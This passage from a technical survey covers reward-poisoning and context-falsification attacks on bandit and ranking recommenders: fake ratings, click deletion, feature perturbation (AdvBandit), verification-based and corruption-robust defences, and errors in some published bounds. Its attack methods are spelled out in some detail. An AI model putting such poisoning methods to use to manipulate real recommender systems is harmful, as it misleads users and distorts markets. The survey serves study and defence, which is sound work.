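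Suppose the learner tries one good restaurant and nine worse ones in rotation, using the confidence radius $\beta(N)$ with $\delta = 1/T$. It is certain to separate the good one from the rest once the radius is below 0.05, a quarter of the gap, which takes 226 verified ratings per restaurant. The learner therefore needs about 2,300 verified ratings in total and incurs a loss of about 410, no matter how many of the other 997,700 ratings are false.

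A logarithmic number of verifications is also necessary. Suppose the attacker replaces every unverified reward with zero. The learner can then learn only from its verified rewards. With $n$ of them, its probability of choosing a wrong arm can't fall faster than exponentially in $n$. To keep regret of order $\log T$, this probability must be at most of order $\log T/T$ in a typical round, so $n$ must be at least of order $\log T$. Rangi and colleagues prove that with only $(\log T)^{1-\alpha}$ verifications, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, regret grows faster than $\log T$.

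Secure-ETC might, with small probability, explore until the end of the run. To avoid this, Rangi and colleagues offer *Secure-UCB*, which picks the arm with the largest

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{400\log T}{N_i}},$$

where the average and the count include only verified rewards. It verifies the reward if the chosen arm has at most $1200\log T/\hat\Delta^2$ of them, where $\hat\Delta$ is a cautious estimate of the gap between the best two arms. Otherwise, it ignores the reward. But ignoring a reward leaves all the averages and counts unchanged, and the bonus depends on the fixed horizon $T$ rather than the current round. The learner must then make the same choice in the next round, and in every round after that. Secure-UCB is therefore also an explore-then-commit algorithm, with a different stopping rule.

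Its expected regret and number of verifications have the same order as Secure-ETC's, but the constants are very large. In the example with one good restaurant, if the verified averages equal the true means, it would still be verifying every rating after a million rounds.

Ties are also a problem. Rangi and colleagues state that their results hold with several best arms, but their stopping rule doesn't seem to allow for ties. In the running example, the nine rivals are equally good, so $\hat\Delta$ would normally stay at zero and Secure-UCB would never stop verifying. Secure-ETC has the same problem if it has to find a single best arm. A company could avoid this by stopping once the remaining restaurants were too close for the difference to matter. Using a tolerance of 0.05 instead of the gap of 0.2 would require about 16 times as many ratings per restaurant, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

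### What a fixed number of verifications can buy

The logarithmic result assumes that the learner can keep verifying until it is sure. Suppose instead that it can verify at most $B$ rewards and the attacker can falsify all the others. Rangi and colleagues prove that every learner then has expected regret of at least order

$$T\sqrt{\frac KB}$$

on some bandit problem. If the learner divides its $B$ verifications evenly, each arm gets $B/K$, too few to detect a gap much smaller than $\sqrt{K/B}$. The proof uses yes-or-no rewards with a gap of $\frac14\sqrt{K/B}$, which the attacker hides by making all the unverified rewards look the same. With ten arms, a million rounds and 1,000 verifications, the gap is 0.025 and the learner loses at least about 15,800. A hundred times as many verifications reduce this lower bound only by a factor of ten.

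The two results don't conflict, because the first holds the gaps fixed as $T$ grows, while the second uses a gap too small for the budget. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the same argument shows that the total of regret and verifications must be at least of order $T^{2/3}$ on some problem.

A learner with few verifications can do better if the attacker is limited too. *Secure-BARBAR* first verifies $B/K$ rewards from each arm and then runs BARBAR, but doesn't let any later estimate stray far from the arm's verified average. A weak attacker can therefore shift an estimate only within that range, however large the budget $C$. Up to logarithmic factors, the term for corruption is

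$$K\min\left\{C,\ T\sqrt{\frac KB}\right\}.$$

The proof also includes a loss of up to $B$ during the verification phase, which the published theorem leaves out. In the example with one good restaurant, a learner can lose at most 200,000. Even with all constants and logarithms set to 1, the second part of the minimum is below that only if $B$ is above 25,000, which is more than ten times the number of verifications that Secure-ETC needs there. Secure-BARBAR's advantage is that its bound holds for any gaps, including ones too small for Secure-ETC to resolve in time.

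Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method for strong attackers that requires knowing the budget $C$. They leave the case of an unknown budget open.

### What could count as a verified reward?

Rangi and colleagues suggest a secure channel or an audit. A secure channel works against an attacker who intercepts ratings between the diner's phone and the learner, but not against one who registers fake accounts, because it would deliver the fake ratings intact. Proof of purchase is not enough either, because the reviewers He and colleagues observed did buy the products, and the sellers later refunded them.

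A restaurant app could instead select and pay a panel of diners whose identities it keeps secret. A large company might be able to afford about 2,300 meals, but the panel would also have to share ordinary users' tastes. If the panel's average rating for each restaurant could be off by 0.1 in either direction, it might not detect a gap of 0.2 between two restaurants, however many meals it ate. An online shop could verify a click by waiting to see whether the customer bought something and kept it. A kept purchase is harder to fake than a click, but purchases are rarer and measure something slightly different.

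If the arms can change, the learner also has to keep verifying rewards. Secure-ETC would keep choosing the same restaurant even if its chef left, because it ignores every rating after it commits. Repeating the search ten times during the run would take about 23,000 verified ratings, only 2.3% of a million rounds.

Rangi and colleagues mention a weaker form of verification as future work, in which the learner can find out whether a reward is false but not what the true reward was. Similarly, a fraud team can identify a fake account without knowing what an honest diner would have written. Such a check could be enough against injected records, since the genuine ratings are still in the data and the learner only has to delete the fakes. If the attacker overwrites genuine ratings, deleting the false ones leaves gaps, and the learner has to recommend the restaurant again to fill them.

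## Do the results carry over to rankings, features and contexts?

In an ordinary bandit, the learner uses a rating of one restaurant only to estimate that restaurant's value. Most recommenders also draw connections between options. They describe each option by its features, account for the user's situation, or show a ranked list instead of a single item. Shared features can protect the learner, because an attacker who falsifies one arm's rewards also changes the learner's estimates for the other arms.

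### Three restaurants and two features

In a *linear bandit*, each arm has a known feature vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers, and its mean reward is $x_i^\top\theta$. All the arms share the weight vector $\theta$, which the learner doesn't know. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, estimates $\theta$ by regularised least squares and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward plus exploration bonus.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which no attack can make LinUCB settle on the target with only a small total change to the rewards. In a restaurant version of this example, diners' ratings depend on the size of the portions and on how spicy the food is compared with the average, and both features have a true weight of 1.

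| Restaurant | Spiciness | Portion size | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot rival | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mild rival | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If an attack succeeded, nearly all the learner's data would be genuine ratings of the target, so its estimated weight for portion size would be close to 1. Let $a$ be the weight for spiciness that the attack induces. The learner then predicts $2 + a$ for the hot rival and $2 - a$ for the mild one. These average 2, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the target's 1 can't be the highest. Making spice look unpopular lowers the hot restaurant's predicted rating but raises the mild one's. Without the mild restaurant, the attack would work, because $a = -2$ gives the hot rival a predicted rating of 0.

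In general, the attacker needs false weights $\tilde\theta$ that agree with the truth about the target but make every rival look worse. Wang and colleagues look for the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\tilde\theta,\,\epsilon}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_K^\top\tilde\theta = x_K^\top\theta, \qquad x_i^\top\tilde\theta \le x_K^\top\tilde\theta - \epsilon \ \text{ for every rival } i, \qquad \|\tilde\theta\| \le 1 .$$

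The last condition keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the oracle attack works again. The attacker replaces each non-target arm's reward with a noisy draw around $x_i^\top\tilde\theta$, and any learner with sublinear regret settles on the target. Otherwise, every attack whose total change to the rewards is sublinear in $T$ fails against LinUCB.

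The theorem guarantees only that some learner with sublinear regret resists the attack. An attack on the three restaurants would still succeed against ordinary UCB, which ignores the features, because the attacker could lower each rival's average separately. The protection also covers only one target at a time. An attacker who wanted to promote the mild restaurant instead could use the weights $-0.2$ and $0.4$. The mild restaurant keeps its true rating of 1, while the hot one appears to have 0.6 and the original target 0.4. Diners lose 2 per round, as much as they would have lost at the original target, so an attacker who only wants to cause regret still fully succeeds.

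Targets that cannot be attacked are also rather special cases. In the example, the average of the two rivals' feature vectors is twice the target's vector. If all the vectors have length 1, any target with a positive mean can be attacked. The attacker can take $\tilde\theta = \mu_K x_K$, which gives each rival a mean of $\mu_K$ times the cosine of the angle between its features and the target's. In ordinary bandits, all the vectors are at right angles, so this choice reduces every rival's mean to zero, as the zeroing attack does.

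### Attacking without knowing the weights

An attacker who doesn't know $\theta$ has to estimate the target's mean. In the first $T_1$ rounds of Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker replaces all rewards with ones that make the target look best, so the learner pulls the target often and the attacker records the target's genuine rewards. In the second stage, the attacker solves the program above with the estimated mean and, if the lead is positive, falsifies only the rivals' rewards.

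Against LinUCB, the best choice is $T_1 = \sqrt T$, which makes the total change to the rewards of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. Against Robust Phased Elimination, a robust learner, the total is of order $T^{4/5}$. At a million rounds, these come to about 32,000 and 63,000, far more than the logarithmic totals for ordinary bandits.

The attack on LinUCB also needs one very large false reward. When the learner first pulls the target in the second stage, the attacker must cancel all the false rewards that the target received in the first stage. If 1,000 of these were each 0.5 too high, the correcting reward would be about $-500$, which any system that checks its ratings would reject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that a test for changes in the rewards could detect the switch between stages.

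The researchers simulated 30 arms with ten features for 10,000 rounds. Both the oracle attack and the two-stage attack made LinUCB and the robust learner pull the target in most rounds, though the robust learner took more manipulation to attack. The researchers redrew each problem until it was attackable, and all the feature vectors had length 1, so the simulations don't show how often real features protect a learner.

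Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the test to linear Markov decision processes, where an action also affects which situation the learner faces next. The attacker has a target policy, which assigns an action to every situation. The program compares long-run values instead of single rewards. With one step per episode, it reduces to the test for linear bandits.

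Experiments applied the vulnerability test to three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, using a neural network trained to describe each task by approximately linear features. The attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classified as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classified as robust. However, the network learned different features each time it was trained, and the same task could be vulnerable with one set and robust with another. The test's result therefore applies only to the task as described by a particular set of features.

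### Rankings that learn from clicks

A ranking learner shows an ordered list and observes which items the user clicks. An attacker can only turn a click into a non-click or the reverse. The attack of Jun and colleagues may require lowering a reward by 0.4 or 1.9, which is impossible with clicks.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first solve this problem for UCB with a single choice per round. The attacker deletes enough clicks on each rival to keep its recorded click rate below a safe level, which is the lower confidence limit for the target's click rate minus a margin $\Delta_0$. At first that level is zero, so the attacker deletes every click on the rivals. As the target collects genuine clicks, the level rises and the attacker can leave some of the rivals' clicks in place. If the level later dips, deleting one click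 may not be enough to bring a rival's rate back below it. The attacker then keeps using the last level it met, which was already safe.

The theorem limits each rival to $1 + 3\log T/\Delta_0^2$ pulls, with a total attack cost of order $\log T$. It wrongly allows any positive $\Delta_0$. It needs the extra condition that $\Delta_0$ is smaller than the target's click rate, because the target's lead can never exceed that rate. For *Glitter*, the unpopular film in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the theorem with $\Delta_0 = 0.1$ would limit the nine rivals to a total of about 37,000 of a million rounds, but UCB's formula gives them about 480,000 when all their clicks are deleted.

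Ranked lists create a further difficulty. Suppose an app lists five of ten restaurants. If the attacker suppressed all nine of the target's rivals, four would still have to fill the list, and the attacker would have to delete their clicks forever. Zuo and colleagues' attacker instead picks four companions for the target at random and suppresses only the other five restaurants. Once the learner has settled on the favoured five, the attacker has almost nothing left to delete.

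The cost depends on how users read the list. Zuo and colleagues study two standard models:

- In the *position-based model*, a user looks at each position with a known probability and clicks if the item there appeals. The bound on how often the learner lists a suppressed item is proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the probability of looking at the last position. With $\kappa = 0.2$, $\Delta_0 = 0.2$ and the settings from the experiments, the five suppressed restaurants appear in at most about 24,000 of a million rounds.
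- In the *cascade model*, a user reads from the top and stops at the first click. If the attacker deletes that click, the user should have read on, so the attacker moves the click to a favoured item further down, if there is one. The total cost is still of order $\log T$. But the bound on how often suppressed items appear is divided by the product of the highest click rates, one for every position but the last. For a list of ten with click rates of one half, this multiplies the bound by 512 and makes it useless at a million rounds.

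An attacker who doesn't know the ranking algorithm can delete a random share of the clicks on each unfavoured item. For example, lowering a click rate from 0.5 to 0.3 requires deleting at least 40% of the clicks. The published attack estimates this share cautiously from the data. Its proof has the same weakness as Liu and Shroff's, because the target's lead shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

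The experiments used the position-based model and ran for 100,000 rounds, with either 16 invented items or 100 films from MovieLens. An attack that suppressed every item except the target failed, even with a cost that grew linearly with the number of rounds. Another attack chose companions for the target and deleted all clicks on the other items. It worked as well as the new attack, but the new attack's cost was 50% lower on the invented items and 40% lower on the films. This is presumably in part because the cruder attack unnecessarily deletes clicks on unpopular items.

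An attack here counts as successful if the target appears anywhere on the list. A restaurant always listed last, where one user in five looks, gains much less than one that is the app's only recommendation. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) presents another attack that works on any ranking algorithm with sublinear regret and leaves the design of robust rankers to future work.

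### Falsifying the context

In a *contextual bandit*, the features change from round to round, for instance with the diner's location or the time of day. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that an attacker can make any learner in this setting choose the target almost always, with a sublinear total change to the rewards. This is consistent with the three-restaurant example because, as Wang and colleagues explain, each arm in the 2020 paper's model has its own weight vector, so falsifying one arm's rewards doesn't affect the others.

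An attacker can also target the context. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes AdvBandit, an attack on learners that predict rewards with a neural network. The attacker can change each feature the learner sees by at most $\varepsilon$ before the learner chooses. The attacker sees the true features and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the learner's parameters.

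The attacker first trains a network to imitate the learner's choices, and retrains it regularly because the learner keeps changing. It then picks rounds in which an attack looks likely to succeed, do harm and go unnoticed. In each of these rounds, it searches for a change in features that would make the imitating network choose a bad arm. The search weighs three goals, which are success, resemblance to normal data and smooth changes over time, and the attacker sets the weights with its own bandit algorithm.

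In the main experiments, the attacker interfered in 200 of 5,000 rounds. On Yelp restaurant data, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time against ordinary neural UCB and 66% against ordinary neural Thompson sampling. They succeeded 58% of the time against RobustBandit, a defence from *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022), and 53% against R-NeuralUCB, another robust learner. R-NeuralUCB's regret averaged 673 over three datasets, which Telikani and Gandomi report as 2.8 times the effect of earlier attacks.

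If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theory assumes, the 200 attacked rounds can contribute at most 200 to that regret. The rest came from the other 4,800 rounds, either because the false features had corrupted the learner's training or because the learner would have incurred that regret without the attack. The attack also doesn't meet the definition of success used for ordinary bandits, because the bad arm changes from round to round and the attacker doesn't interfere in most rounds.

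The theoretical guarantee is unreliable. Its lower bound on the learner's regret is the number of attacks times an average of $\Delta - 2L\varepsilon$, minus smaller terms. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the bad one, and $L$ limits how fast the mean reward changes with the features. This quantity is largest when $\varepsilon = 0$, which would mean that an attacker does the most harm by changing nothing. The sign appears to be reversed, because the attacker can close the gap only if $2L\varepsilon$ is at least $\Delta$.

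Zeng and colleagues did not extend fake data injection to contextual bandits, and none of these papers on features and contexts considers it. The three-restaurant argument settles one case for linear bandits. If the number of fake records is a vanishing share of $T$ and their values are bounded, the target's genuine ratings still fix the weight for portion size, and LinUCB still can't rank the target first, even though the attacker can rate any restaurant at any time.

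### Robust learners with features

Features also help a learner that expects an attack. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, combine arm elimination with regression. In each epoch, the learner picks a small set of arms whose features together reveal the means of all the surviving arms. It pulls each arm in the set at least a minimum number of times, averages its rewards and estimates $\theta$ from the averages. It then drops arms that look inferior, with an allowance for a strong attacker's budget $C$ like the one in the widened confidence intervals for ordinary bandits. The regret is of order

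$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + d^{3/2}\,C\log T$$

if the learner knows $C$. If it doesn't, the allowance shrinks from epoch to epoch and the regret grows by a term of order $C^2$. The number of arms appears only inside a logarithm. For ordinary bandits the corruption term is $KC$, so the change matters most for large catalogues. Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid regret of order $dC$.

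This method needs to pull arms with the same features many times, which is impossible if the context keeps changing. Ding and colleagues therefore use LinUCB with a larger exploration bonus. When $C$ is unknown, RobustBandit divides the run into blocks and uses a version of Exp3 to choose which budget to assume in each. Its regret is of order $\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, and the guarantee covers both falsified contexts and falsified rewards. Over the 5,000 rounds of the AdvBandit experiments, this bound exceeds 5,000 once $C$ reaches 8, even with a single feature.

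*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* achieves regret of the much better order $d\sqrt T + dC$ for falsified rewards, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) summarises the method as weighting each observation according to its uncertainty. A reward for an unfamiliar combination of features moves the estimate a long way, so an attacker would save the budget for such rounds, and giving these rewards less weight removes that advantage.

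Two papers from 2026 extend this guarantee to harder settings. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise so extreme that its variance may be infinite. Its learner replaces squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and its computation per round doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the noise has finite variance, the regret has the same order as before. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the regret is of order $d\,T^{2/3} + d\,T^{1/6}C$, so at a million rounds each unit of corruption can add ten times as much regret as it can under finite variance. This matters for a shop that learns from the amounts customers spend, but ratings and clicks have no extreme values.

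Di and Gu let the weights $\theta$ change arbitrarily from round to round while a strong attacker falsifies the rewards. Unlike Tsallis-INF, their algorithm limits the influence of each reward regardless of the probability of the choice. Its bound is $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$, whereas the first term of the best earlier bound was $\sqrt{d^3T}$. The learner must know $C$, and the method takes too much computation to be practical for very large or continuous sets of options.

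The table compares the bounds for 1,000 restaurants with five features, a million rounds and a budget of 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and "none" means the bound exceeds a million.

| Learner | Setting | Knows $C$? | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals, no features | Fixed arms | Yes | $\sqrt{KT} + KC$ | 132,000 |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Fixed features | Yes | $\sqrt{dT} + d^{3/2}C$ | 3,400 |
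| Bogunovic and colleagues | Fixed features | No | $\sqrt{dT} + d^{3/2}C + C^2$ | 13,400 |
| Ding and colleagues | Changing contexts, possibly falsified | No | $\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$ | none |
| Uncertainty weighting | Changing contexts | Yes | $d\sqrt T + dC$ | 5,500 |
| Tani and Futami | Changing contexts, moments up to 1.5 | Yes | $d\,T^{2/3} + d\,T^{1/6}C$ | 55,000 |
| Di and Gu | Changing weights | Yes | $\sqrt{dT} + dC$ | 2,700 |

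These bounds assume that the mean reward is exactly linear in the features. If the best linear prediction for each restaurant is off by 0.01, the learner's data look as though an attacker had changed every reward by 0.01, which makes $C$ 10,000 over a million rounds. With five features, $dC$ is 50,000. A learner that isn't given the size of the error has no useful guarantee, because $C^2$ is a hundred times the number of rounds.
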